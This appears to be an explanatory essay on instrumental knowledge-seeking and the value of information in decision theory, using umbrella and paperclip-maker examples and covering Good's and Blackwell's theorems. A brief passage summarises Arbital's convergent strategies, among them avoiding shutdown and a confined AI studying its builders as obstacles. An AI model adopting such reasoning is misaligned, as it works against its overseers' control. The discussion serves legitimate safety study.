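# Knowledge as a means to a goal: why an agent would model the world, gather evidence and run experiments

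## What does it mean to seek knowledge as a means to a goal?

Instrumental knowledge-seeking is the pursuit of knowledge for the sake of something else. An agent that places no value on knowledge itself still has a reason to learn about the world, because better beliefs tend to lead to better choices. Doctors order blood tests and oil companies drill trial wells for this reason. Researchers who study advanced AI became interested in this reasoning because it seems to hold for almost any goal. A machine meant to make paperclips and one meant to cure a disease would both do better with a good understanding of their surroundings. However, a fact is worth learning for this reason only if it could change what the agent does.

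### Agents, beliefs and choices

An *agent* is anything that chooses *actions* to bring something about. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcribed lecture to AI researchers, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system in nearly these words. He added that the definition covered any goal and any kind of system, including neural networks and theorem provers. In this literature, saying that a program "wants" or "believes" something describes how it chooses and leaves open whether it feels anything.

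A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does, given what it has observed. A *hypothesis* is one way the world might be, described precisely enough to determine how likely each observation would be if the hypothesis were true. The agent gives each hypothesis a *probability*, which here means a degree of belief between 0 and 1. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

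Suppose a woman leaving the house is deciding whether to take her umbrella. A dry day without it is worth 10 to her, and a soaking is worth 0. A day with it is worth 8 whatever the weather, because carrying it is a small nuisance.

| Action | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected utility at 30% chance of rain | At 10% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
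| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 4 |

If she thinks the chance of rain is 30%, she takes the umbrella, since taking it has an expected value of 8 and leaving it has an expected value of 7. Suppose she looks at the forecast first. A forecast of dry weather lowers her probability of rain to 10%, and she leaves the umbrella at home. A forecast of rain raises it to 60%, and she takes it. (The numbers are consistent if the forecast is for dry weather on six mornings in ten.) Looking at the forecast and taking the umbrella only if it predicts rain is a policy, and it is better than always taking the umbrella or always leaving it, provided that looking takes almost no time or effort. Decision theorists use the term *value of information* for the expected gain from choosing after an observation instead of before it.

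The forecast helps her because one of its two possible results would change her mind. Her neighbour, who always carries an umbrella, gains nothing from the same forecast, however accurate it is. Even the first woman doesn't need most of the precision in a good forecast. Her two options are equally good when the chance of rain is 20%, so she only needs to know whether the chance is above or below that. She should do the same thing whether it is 60% or 70%.

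### Terminal and instrumental goals

An agent wants a *terminal goal* for its own sake, and pursues an *instrumental goal* only because doing so helps with a terminal goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls terminal goals "final goals" and gives deliberately odd examples, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi forever. He argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If so, a very capable machine need not have anything like scientific curiosity among its final goals, and any interest it takes in facts may be purely instrumental.

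An agent can reliably do something without having an urge to do it, because it expects the action to help it reach a goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, a page from a now discontinued online encyclopedia, illustrates this with a joke about air travel. In the joke, nobody boards an aeroplane without a ticket, so all the passengers must enjoy buying tickets and would probably buy another if someone offered one. In fact, the passengers bought tickets because they wanted to go somewhere and expected the ticket to get them there, so a passenger whose trip falls through stops wanting the ticket.

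The same page puts the point in symbols. Let $U_k$ be the utility function of some agent, that is, the rule that assigns a utility to each outcome, and let $\Pi$ be the set of policies open to it. The agent then picks

$$\pi_k = \underset{\pi_i \in \Pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U_k \mid \pi_i]$$

which means the policy with the highest expected utility. Suppose that $X$ is some broad class of policies, for example those that include looking at relevant evidence. The chosen policy may well fall inside $X$ even though $U_k$ contains no mention of evidence. Nothing in the agent's goals has to reward looking. (Human beings are a partial exception, since evolution has given them a separate taste for finding things out.) An extra reward might even get in the way. LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, a later copy of the page, makes this argument about resources: a paperclip-making machine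 that also valued resources for themselves might hoard its steel when it should be bending it into paperclips. A machine that valued facts for themselves could go wrong in a similar way, by studying steel indefinitely.

Arbital calls a class of policies $X$ a *convergent instrumental strategy* when the best policies for most goals fall inside it. Its semi-formal test starts with all the programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple programming language and keeps those that can serve as workable utility functions. $X$ counts as convergent if at least 90% of these seem to have their best findable policy in $X$. The page describes the 90% threshold as arbitrary, and nobody is supposed to run the count. Applying the test means making an informed guess about what most goals would require, so a claim of convergence based on it is much weaker than a theorem.

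### Omohundro and Bostrom on knowledge

The idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims entered the AI literature chiefly through *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008). Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He was most concerned with self-knowledge. In the lecture, he explained that a system that can rewrite its own software can improve its performance for the whole of its future, but a rewrite that subtly altered its goals would make it work against its present goals for just as long. The system therefore has good reason to study its own workings before changing them, and to work out what its goals are. Omohundro (2007) had also described a "creativity drive" that leads to new concepts, algorithms and theorems, which is closer to what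 most people mean by knowledge.

Omohundro relied on a result from economics, the expected utility theorem. As he states it, any agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility and must update its probabilities by Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence), or else it can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This traveller drives round in circles, burning fuel, because each leg looks like an improvement. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to look for all such flaws in itself and remove them, unless the repair took too many resources.

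Bostrom kept the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. Most people file a tax return, he points out, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He also found the argument from exploitation less convincing than Omohundro did. A clever bookmaker can take money from someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability, but an agent that doesn't expect to meet one, or that never bets, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of fixing them. Omohundro had already made an exception for repairs that take too many resources, so the two views are closer than they first appear. They differ over how often a repair would be worthwhile, and neither writer tries to measure that.

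Bostrom writes that agents will tend to value many kinds of information instrumentally, because it improves their decisions, but he describes several exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. Because knowledge takes time and effort to acquire and space to store, an agent may reasonably prefer to have less of it. Some agents may have ignorance of certain facts as a final goal. Others may benefit from not knowing something because of how other agents would respond, for instance where a commitment or a reputation is at stake. To illustrate that thinking uses resources, Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

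A footnote in the same paper gives a contrasting case. An agent whose whole goal is to make 32 paperclips still has something to learn after making them, because it can never be quite certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification. If it has no better use for its resources, it will keep checking, though each check is worth less than the one before. So an agent with a modest goal can still gather a great deal of evidence when doing so takes few resources, while one with an ambitious goal may gather very little if somebody else already has the answer.

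### The six lines on knowledge

Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* is a long list of strategies that might serve most goals. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the founders meant the site as a successor to Wikipedia, and the project ended in 2017. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, an introduction to the surviving material, dates the writing to about 2015–2017 and names Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Paul Christiano among the contributors. The list has no named author or date. Its parent page, *Instrumental Convergence*, contains a remark that begins "As of 2016", and the American Social Science Research Council catalogues that page as Yudkowsky (2025), where 2025 appears to be the date of the LessWrong copy. Yudkowsky is therefore the likeliest author of the list, and 2015–2017 the likeliest date, but both are inferences.

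The list starts from an imaginary accident. An organisation builds an AI for some sensible purpose, and through a mistake the AI ends up wanting to fill the universe with copies of a tiny pattern that happens to look like a paperclip. This goal is so arbitrary that any strategy which serves it, and which has nothing in particular to do with paperclips, probably serves a great many other goals too. Most of the entries concern matter, energy, computing power and the avoidance of shutdown. Six lines at the end of the part on cognition concern knowledge. In paraphrase, they tell the agent to:

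1. model the world accurately, insofar as different possible worlds, or different probabilities for them, call for different best strategies;
2. gain evidence that distinguishes between credible hypotheses which call for different best strategies;
3. increase sensory bandwidth (take in more data per second) where it bears on relevant, unknown parts of the environment;
4. perform experiments, which means setting up events whose observable results will differ between relevant hypotheses;
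5. do whatever seems as if it might help with the much larger set of hypotheses that the agent is not considering;
6. have a separable world-model, or "beliefs", to the extent that this makes planning and updating more efficient.

The first two lines generalize the umbrella example. A paperclip-maker that is unsure whether there is iron under the north hill or the south hill should find out, because the answer decides where it digs. If it is also unsure whether a volcano or a river laid the iron down, but would dig in the same place either way, it doesn't need to resolve that second uncertainty. The first line rightly covers probabilities as well as possibilities, because the woman with the umbrella considers the same two hypotheses before and after the forecast, and only their weights change. The word "relevant" restricts the third and fourth lines in the same way. The paperclip-maker has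 reason to point a camera at the hills, but not at the clouds unless they affect the digging.

"Accurate" therefore has a narrower sense here than in ordinary speech. The first line requires accuracy only where an error would hinder the agent. How much of the world that includes depends on the agent's goal and situation. In an example further down the list, an AI confined by its builders has reason to learn the causal laws of its surroundings, and even to infer facts about its builders from its own code. Although these facts are not about paperclips, they matter because the builders are an obstacle to the AI's goal of making paperclips.

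The sixth line has a different kind of condition, about efficiency. A separable world-model is one that the agent keeps apart from its goals and plans, so that one change of belief can affect many decisions. Someone who learns that it will rain can use that belief to decide about the umbrella, the washing and the bicycle. A creature with a fixed habit for each occasion would have to change each habit separately. The condition allows for the case of a creature with only one decision to make, for which a habit may well be more efficient.

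Unlike the others, the fifth line does not mention strategies, and "whatever seems like it might help" is hardly an instruction. This is because the method in the second line does not work for a hypothesis the agent has never thought of. That method is to compare what the hypotheses predict and look where the predictions differ, and here the agent has no prediction to compare. The woman in the example has considered only rain and dry weather. If the real threat to her clothes is a burst water main on her street, the forecast will not help her, and nothing in her calculation gives her a reason to look at the street. According to the fifth line, such cases outnumber the ones the agent has considered, but it offers no method for dealing with them.

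### What a claim of convergence leaves open

Arbital's parent page stresses that a convergence claim is about most goals, by default. Anyone can construct an exception, such as an agent that wants to make paperclips without using superconductors. The usual advantages of superconductors don't matter to that agent. Similarly, an agent that wants to stay ignorant of something is an exception to the claim that agents will seek knowledge.

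To claim that most agents would run a certain experiment, one must also compare it with the best alternative, not just show that it helps. Paying one seller $20,000 for a ticket to San Francisco beats staying at home for a traveller who wants to get there, but not if another seller charges $400. The best alternative to an experiment might be asking an expert, as Bostrom suggests, or choosing an action that works tolerably well whichever hypothesis is true. Claims about broader strategies are safer. For most goals, it is harder to find a better strategy than gathering relevant evidence when doing so takes few resources than to find a better one than building a particle accelerator.

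An agent will also abandon a convergent strategy when doing so serves its goal better. A chess program will sacrifice a pawn at once if that makes checkmate more likely, even though it may seem protective of its pawns because it seldom gives one away for nothing. Similarly, an agent that usually gathers evidence before it acts will act without it when the delay would set back its goal more than the evidence could help.

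Finally, the claim is about the range of possible agents, not any particular one. Designers who try to build an exception may succeed. A system may also be too limited to work out that a piece of knowledge would serve its goal. In 2016, a decade ago, the page judged that machine-learning programs were well short of the abilities that would make such reasoning visible. The page also describes another route to similar behaviour: training rewards a system whenever its goals go better, which strengthens useful habits that the system never reasoned its way to. Bostrom warns that even when an agent does recognise the instrumental reasons, its behaviour may be hard to predict. An observer might be confident that it will try to learn whatever its goal requires without knowing what it will look at first.

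## How much is a piece of evidence worth to an agent that has a decision to make?

In the umbrella example, the woman who looks at the forecast has an expected utility of 9 on the six mornings in ten when she leaves the umbrella at home and 8 on the other four, an average of 8.6. If she never looked, her expected utility would be 8, so the forecast is worth 0.6 to her. She should get it only if the trouble of doing so lowers her utility by less than that, which is under a third of the 2 she loses by carrying the umbrella on a dry day.

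### Why free evidence never has a negative value

The same calculation works for any decision. Let $u(a, H_i)$ be the utility of taking action $a$ when hypothesis $H_i$ is true, and let $P(H_i)$ be the agent's present probability for that hypothesis. An agent that chooses now can expect

$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_i P(H_i)\,u(a,H_i).$$

Suppose that it can make an observation first, with possible results $E_1$, $E_2$ and so on. After each result it will revise its probabilities and take whichever action is then best. Before it looks, it can expect

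$$V_{\text{look}} = \sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_a \sum_i P(H_i \mid E_k)\,u(a,H_i).$$

The value of information is $V_{\text{look}} - V_{\text{now}}$. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two quantities differ only in the order of choosing an action and averaging over the possible results. An agent that chooses now has to pick one action for all the results, while an agent that looks first can pick an action for each result before averaging.

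This difference can never be negative. Let $a_0$ be the best action on present evidence. After any result $E_k$ the agent can still take $a_0$, so the action it does take must be at least as good:

$$\max_a \sum_i P(H_i \mid E_k)\,u(a,H_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i P(H_i \mid E_k)\,u(a_0,H_i).$$

If we multiply both sides by $P(E_k)$ and add up over all the results, the left side becomes $V_{\text{look}}$. The right side becomes $V_{\text{now}}$, because the probabilities the agent might have after looking average out to the ones it has now: $\sum_k P(E_k)\,P(H_i \mid E_k) = P(H_i)$. So $V_{\text{look}} \ge V_{\text{now}}$.

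The two are equal only if $a_0$ is still a best action after every result that has some chance of occurring. In that case the value of the evidence is zero, no matter how much the agent learns from it. Otherwise the value is positive.

The statistician L. J. Savage gave the reason, quoted in Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*: "the person is free to ignore the observation". An agent that looks can still ignore the result, so it loses no options by looking. The proof assumes that looking uses up nothing the agent values and leaves the world as it was, and that the agent expects to update by Bayes' rule and then choose its best action. A later section covers cases where one of these assumptions fails.

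### Where the theorem came from

The theorem resolves an old puzzle about probability. Some philosophers, including John Maynard Keynes, held that a probability is a logical relation between a conclusion and a body of evidence. On that view, a racehorse has one probability of winning relative to the fact that the champion jockey will ride it and another relative to everything anyone knows about the race, and both are correct. In 1957 A. J. Ayer asked why a gambler should then prefer the probability that rests on more evidence. I. J. Good replied in a three-page note in 1967 that a gambler who maximises expected utility should use all the evidence available at negligible cost, because using it never lowers the expected utility of the bet and often raises it.

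Others had found the same answer before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, lists several, including Savage, who proved the theorem in a 1954 book, and Frank Ramsey, who sketched it in a two-page note he never published. Torsell's main subject is Janina Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician whose paper appeared in 1931, shortly after she spent a year in Cambridge.

Hosiasson considered a long series of bets. In Torsell's illustration, somebody draws coins of various colours from a bag and tosses them. Red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue coins 30%, and the average over the whole bag is 50%. Before each toss, a gambler picks one bet from a fixed menu. A gambler who can't see the colours will pick the same bet every time. One who can see them could also make that bet, and will switch only when another has a higher expectation for that colour. The better-informed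 gambler's total expectation over the series therefore can't be lower. Hosiasson also showed that if the probabilities match the actual frequencies, the better-informed gambler will win at least as much as the other.

Good's theorem covers many more decisions than Hosiasson's series of bets. But Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, argues that the real contribution was to define the value of evidence as the expected utility of the choices it will lead to, a definition he traces to Hosiasson's paper. The theorem follows from that definition in a few lines.

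### The ore under the hill

Evidence can be very informative and still be worth nothing. Suppose a paperclip-maker owns a hill with iron ore in it. It can dig an open pit (method A) or sink a shaft (method B), but it has the resources for only one. It gives some probability to each of three hypotheses: the ore is near the surface and came from a volcano (H1), the ore lies deep (H2), or the ore is near the surface and a river laid it down (H3). The payoffs are in thousands of paperclips.

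| Method | H1: shallow, volcanic (probability 0.4) | H2: deep (0.4) | H3: shallow, from a river (0.2) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open pit | 100 | 40 | 100 | 76 |
| B: shaft | 60 | 90 | 60 | 72 |

Without further evidence, the paperclip-maker digs the pit. If it could find out for certain which hypothesis is true, it would dig a pit for shallow ore and a shaft for deep ore, and would expect 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 + 0.2 × 100 = 96. This is 20 more than it expects from digging the pit without further evidence, so perfect information is worth 20, and no weaker evidence about the ore can be worth more. The whole gain comes from H2, where the shaft yields 50 more than the pit.

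Suppose a chemical test of the soil can reveal the origin of shallow ore, distinguishing H1 from H3 perfectly. If the ore is deep, the test reads "river" one time in three and "volcano" the rest of the time. A reading of "volcano" rules out H3 and leaves H1 with a probability of 0.6 and H2 with 0.4. A reading of "river" rules out H1 and leaves H3 with 0.6 and H2 with 0.4. Either reading eliminates one of the paperclip-maker's three hypotheses but leaves the probability of deep ore at 0.4. The pit is still worth 76 and the shaft 72, so the test is worth nothing to the paperclip-maker because it would choose the pit whatever the result.

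A seismic test for depth gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the ore is deep or shallow. It reads "deep" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. The probability of deep ore then rises to about 0.73, and the shaft (81.8) is better than the pit (56.4). The test reads "shallow" with probability 0.56. The probability of deep ore then falls to about 0.14, and the pit (91.4) is better than the shaft (64.3). If the paperclip-maker plans to run the test, it can expect 0.44 × 81.8 + 0.56 × 91.4, or about 87.2. The test is worth 11.2, the difference between this and the 76 it can expect without the test.

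We can check this figure by looking at the cases where the test changes what the paperclip-maker does. In 32% of cases the ore is deep and the test reads "deep", so the paperclip-maker sinks a shaft and gains 50. In 12% of cases the ore is shallow but the test reads "deep", so it sinks a shaft when it should have dug a pit, and loses 40. In all other cases it digs the pit, as it would have done without the test. The net gain is 16 − 4.8 = 11.2. About one time in eight, then, the free evidence leaves the paperclip-maker worse off than it would have been without it. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it is about what an agent can expect before it sees the result.

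### Bits and value

Information theory has its own measure of how much an agent learns. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An agent with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ has $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits of uncertainty, and the information in a test is the number of bits by which it reduces that uncertainty on average. The paperclip-maker starts with 1.52 bits of uncertainty. After either result of the origin test, it has two hypotheses left, at 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.97 bits of uncertainty, so the test carries about 0.55 bits.

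| Evidence | Bits | Expected payoff | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Origin test | 0.55 | 76 | 0 |
| Depth test, right 80% of the time | 0.27 | 87.2 | 11.2 |
| Depth test, always right | 0.97 | 96 | 20 |
| Perfect information | 1.52 | 96 | 20 |

The origin test provides twice as many bits as the 80% depth test but has no value for the decision, so an agent that chose between them by counting bits would run the wrong one. A depth test that is always right has the full value of perfect information, even though it doesn't show whether shallow ore came from a volcano or a river.

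Relevant evidence can be worthless too. Wheeler states the condition for a positive value correctly, but then describes the exception as an experiment that is "irrelevant (i.e., probabilistically independent)". The origin test doesn't fit this description, since its result always rules out a hypothesis. Its result is independent of the ore's depth, which is all that bears on the choice of method, but a weak enough test for depth is also worthless, even though its result does depend on the depth.

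### Why a little evidence can be worth nothing

Let $p$ be the probability that the ore is deep. The pit has an expected payoff of $100 - 60p$ and the shaft has one of $60 + 30p$, so the two are equal when $p$ is 4/9, or about 44.4%. The paperclip-maker starts with $p$ at 40%. A test can change its choice only if some possible result would raise $p$ above 4/9.

For a depth test that is right with probability $q$, a reading of "deep" raises the probability of deep ore to

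$$\frac{0.4\,q}{0.4\,q + 0.6\,(1-q)},$$

which is more than 4/9 only if $q$ is more than 6/11, or about 54.5%. A test that is right 52% of the time is better than a coin toss and bears directly on the question that matters. It is still worth nothing, because the paperclip-maker will dig the pit whatever the reading. Above 54.5% the value of the test is $44q - 24$, so each extra percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.44, up to 20 for a perfect test. The first four and a half points above a coin toss are worth nothing. (A test that is right less than half the time is as useful as one that is wrong equally often, since an agent can simply reverse its readings, so the scale starts at 50%.)

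In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gave general conditions for this pattern, under which the marginal value of a very small amount of information is zero. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, gives the intuition. If an agent has a limited number of actions worth considering, each is best over a region of possible beliefs. An agent whose beliefs lie inside one of these regions gains nothing from evidence that moves them only slightly, because the same action remains best.

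Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, point out that if a small amount of information is worth nothing but a large amount is worth something, information must have increasing returns over some range. Most goods have diminishing returns; a second loaf of bread, for example, is usually worth less than the first. An agent that judged a line of inquiry by the value of the first weak test could give up too early, because several weak tests can be worth running together even when none is worth running alone. This matters for choosing sequences of experiments, which the next section discusses.

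*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition under which the first small amount of information has zero marginal value to an agent, whatever its preferences. The condition depends only on how the information builds up from nothing.

But Whitmeyer argues that the result depends on how one measures the amount of information and on who chooses the experiment that provides it. He measures information by how far the evidence moves the agent's beliefs on average (the number of bits is one such measure). He proves that if the agent gets the most useful experiment for each amount of information, the returns to information are diminishing or constant, and even a tiny amount has some value. If an adversary instead picks the least useful experiment for each amount, the first small amount has no value from almost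 any starting point.

The ore example shows why. A depth test that is right 54% of the time carries about 0.004 bits and is worth nothing. A probe that comes back blank 199 times in 200, and otherwise reveals the depth with certainty, carries about 0.005 bits but is worth 20/200, or 0.1. The probe is worth more because it can change the paperclip-maker's decision when it reveals the depth, while the weak test shifts its beliefs slightly every time but never enough to change the decision. So Radner and Stiglitz's result applies to evidence that arrives as a faint signal, which is fairly common, but not to every small amount of evidence.

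### Which evidence is better for every goal?

All of these values depend on the paperclip-maker's goal, and a machine with a different goal can rank the origin test and the 80% depth test in the opposite order. Suppose a second machine has the same beliefs about the hill and the same two methods of digging, but collects crystals. The pit will give it 100 crystals if the ore is shallow and volcanic, 50 if the ore is deep, and none if a river laid the ore down. The shaft will give it 50 in every case. Without evidence it prefers the pit, which has an expected yield of 60 crystals. If the origin test reads "river", the pit's expected yield falls to 20 and the machine sinks a shaft instead, so the origin test is worth 10 crystals to it. The 80% depth test is worth nothing to it, because the pit is still the better choice after either reading.

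Some pairs of tests, though, rank in the same order for every goal. Suppose a careless clerk passes on the result of the 80% depth test but reports the opposite one time in six. The clerk's report is right 70% of the time, and it adds nothing for anyone who can read the instrument. Statisticians call the report a *garbled* version of the test. One experiment is a garbling of another if somebody could reproduce it by randomly scrambling the other's results, without any further knowledge of the truth.

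In 1951, the statistician David Blackwell proved that one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision problem if and only if the second is a garbled version of the first.

Half of the theorem is easy. An agent with the better experiment can't be worse off, because it could always scramble the results itself and then do whatever it would have done with the worse one. The other half, which is surprising, is that if neither experiment is a garbling of the other, each is strictly better than the other for some goal. The origin test and the depth test are such a pair, and the two machines on the hill have such goals.

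Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, also showed that any experiment is exactly as useful, in every decision, as a report of only how likely its result was under each hypothesis relative to the others. The physical form of the experiment doesn't matter, so a seismograph and a drill are equally useful if their readings distinguish deep ore from shallow equally well. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, added that when there are just two hypotheses, experiments can be compared entirely by their rates of false alarms and misses.

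An experiment that is better in Blackwell's sense always carries at least as many bits as its garbled version. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that the better experiment spreads the agent's possible later beliefs more widely and reduces expected uncertainty at least as much on every measure from a broad class, which includes bits. But an experiment with more bits need not be better in Blackwell's sense, as the origin test shows.

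Perez-Richet (2017), in *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem*, proves the version of the theorem that is most useful for claims about convergence. He holds the agent's initial probabilities and its set of actions fixed, and lets only the utility function vary. A claim of convergence needs this comparison between agents that have the same knowledge and options but different goals. The proof depends on how well an agent can match its actions to the state of the world, for instance by sinking shafts mostly where the ore is deep. A better experiment makes more such matchings possible, and an agent with any goal can choose from the larger set.

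This supports the second line of Arbital's list, about gaining evidence, more firmly than an informed guess about most goals would. If evidence is free and the theorem's assumptions hold, every agent with a goal of this kind, including the paperclip-maker and the crystal-collector, would accept the 80% depth test over the 70% test or no test, though some would be indifferent. When neither of two tests is a garbling of the other, the theorem doesn't give a ranking that all these agents share.

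### What happens when evidence has a price

Agents agree even less about which tests to run when the tests use up resources. Suppose that the 80% depth test uses up enough steel for 8,000 paperclips and the 70% test uses up enough for 3,000. In the table's units, the tests are worth 11.2 and 6.8 to the paperclip-maker before subtracting the steel, and 3.2 and 3.8 after. It should therefore run the 70% test, which is the garbled one. A paperclip-maker with twice as much ore at stake would gain 14.4 from the 80% test and 10.6 from the 70% test after subtracting the same amounts of steel, so it should run the 80% test. The crystal-collector should run neither, but would run the origin test if it used up fewer than 10 crystals.

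So agents with different goals can agree that more informative evidence is better and still use their resources to gather different evidence, or none. This is another reason it is safer to claim that such agents will converge on gathering evidence in general than on running any particular experiment.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow makes the related objection to Bostrom that something can be useful to an agent without the agent having good reason to pursue it. He points out that most people could do more with a billion dollars, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. He thinks that people arguing about advanced AI often assume a machine will probably try to get something just because it would be useful to the machine.

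### Would random goals favour gathering evidence?

Gallow also has a more radical objection. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown, and treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. To make the draw neutral, he assumes that no possible world is more likely than another to suit Sia, that her desires are as likely to fall a given distance above the average as the same distance below it, and that how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes any other. He then proves that for any two actions in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second.

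In his analysis, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no such tendency towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement, the last of which is the item on Bostrom's list closest to gathering knowledge. He suggests that Sia may even be less likely to choose enhancement, because she can't predict what she will choose once she is cleverer.

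If Sia owned the hill, Gallow's result would make her as likely to prefer digging a pit straight away as to prefer running the depth test and following its reading. This is consistent with the theorem that free evidence never hurts, because the theorem is about agents who don't care whether they looked. In Gallow's model, Sia's desires are about complete histories of the world, including whether she ran the test. Because he draws the value of each history separately, she may find "tested, then dug a pit in shallow ore" wonderful and "dug a pit in shallow ore without testing" dreadful. An agent like that cares strongly about testing itself, so the test isn't free for her.

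Gallow includes such desires because real decisions are about whole histories, and assuming that Sia doesn't mind being interrupted, for instance, means assuming something about what she wants. Still, his assumption of independence is very strong. Most goals that anyone can describe, including odd ones such as making paperclips, give similar values to similar histories. A paperclip-maker values two histories equally if they contain the same number of paperclips, whichever instruments it used along the way. If "most goals" means most goals of this sort, the theorem applies to them directly.

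Critics of the paper object instead that its models leave out the actions in dispute. For example, a machine might be able to make a million small changes to the world, one after another, and its first move could be to improve its tools so that every later change is larger. Gallow may well be right that, for any complete sequence of moves that begins with better tools and any that doesn't, a random goal is equally likely to favour either. But for nearly all goals, the *best* sequence could still begin with better tools, because the machine can then reach more of the outcomes it might want. Comparing complete sequences two at a time doesn't show which first move the best ones share. Arbital's definition of convergence, under which the best policies for most goals fall into one broad class, concerns that first move.

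The same difference appears in the hill example. Sia has two policies without the test, pit or shaft, and four with it, because she can choose either method after either reading. In any pair of these six policies, each is equally likely to be the better one, but four of the six begin with the test, which counts in favour of testing. This is an instance of the tendency Gallow describes towards choices that allow for more choices. The tendency he describes against leaving things to chance counts against testing, because a policy that depends on a reading has a less predictable outcome. If Sia's desires follow a bell curve, the best of the six policies begins with the test only slightly more than half the time.

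The critics' reply is weak for a single test before a single decision and most plausible for knowledge of how the world works, which can improve thousands of later choices, much as better tools would. But they argue from what one would expect to find in a rich environment and offer no proof, as Gallow does. His point about pursuit also holds whichever side is right about random goals. In one of his examples, Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and any time she spent improving herself first would delay the delivery.

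## How does an agent choose which experiments to run, and when to stop?

Most questions take more than one test to settle, so after each result the agent has to decide whether to run another test and, if so, which. An obvious method is to work out the value of each available test, subtract the value of the time and resources it would use, and run the test with the highest net value, stopping when no test has a positive net value. Decision theorists call this method *myopic* because the agent looks only one test ahead, and it can fail even in very simple cases.

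### Why it fails to price tests one at a time

Suppose two fair coins lie covered on a table, and an agent wins 1 if it says correctly whether they match and nothing otherwise. If it guesses without looking, it expects to win 0.5. If it looks at one coin, the other is still equally likely to match it or not, so the agent still expects 0.5 and the look was worth 0. If it looks at both, it is sure to win, so the two looks together are worth 0.5. A myopic agent, which considers only one look ahead, would not give up even 0.01 for the first look.

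An agent that considers both looks together should pay for them if each costs less than 0.25. If each costs 0.3, the agent should buy neither. But if somebody showed it one coin for free, it should pay 0.3 to see the other, because that look would then be worth 0.5. So whether a test is worth running depends on which tests the agent has already run.

Krause and Guestrin (2014) explain in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* why an agent can do badly by always picking the best next observation. The agent may need several observations before it has reason to change its action. On the hill in the ore example, two independent depth tests that are each right 54% of the time are worth about 750 paperclips together, but either test alone is worth nothing. Always picking the best next observation would get at least 63% of the greatest value that the same number of observations could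 give if the value of information were *submodular*, meaning that each extra observation added less than the one before.

For weak tests like these, the agent can treat a run of repeated measurements as one test. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) shows that returns diminish once the agent has measured each option often enough, or if its measurements are precise enough. Repeating measurements doesn't help with the coins, since a second look at the same coin adds no information.

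The exact solution is to price whole plans. Let $b$ stand for the agent's present probabilities, and let $c_t$ be the cost of test $t$. The most the agent can expect from here on is

$$W(b) = \max\Big\{\max_a \mathbb{E}_b[u(a)],\ \max_t \big(-c_t + \mathbb{E}[W(b')]\big)\Big\},$$

where $b'$ stands for its probabilities after the result of the test. The left-hand term is what it can expect if it stops testing and acts. The right-hand term is what it can expect if it runs the best next test and then carries on in the best way. It should stop when the left-hand term is at least as large as the other.

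To use the formula, the agent has to work backwards from every state of knowledge it might reach. With 20 yes-or-no tests, there can be about 3.5 billion such states, because each test may have come out yes, come out no, or not been run. The problem is also formally hard, so researchers have looked for rules that an agent can compute quickly and that come reasonably close to the best plan.

### Tests that reduce uncertainty and tests that improve the choice

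In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing experiments by how many bits of information they are expected to provide about the hypotheses. This works for the two coins. They have four equally likely combinations of heads and tails, which is two bits of uncertainty, and looking at either coin removes one bit.

But in the ore example, an agent that counted bits would have picked the wrong test. According to *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* (2023), the operations researcher Ronald Howard raised a similar objection in 1966 and proposed measuring information by what a decision-maker would pay for it.

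In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) constructed cases in which each approach does very badly. In one of them, a machine has one of 100 equally likely faults, and each fault has its own test. Restarting the machine fixes any of the first 99 faults, but the last requires replacing the motor. The mechanic needs only the test for the motor fault. But all 100 tests provide the same number of bits about which fault it is, so a mechanic who chooses tests by that number may run about 50 of them on average.

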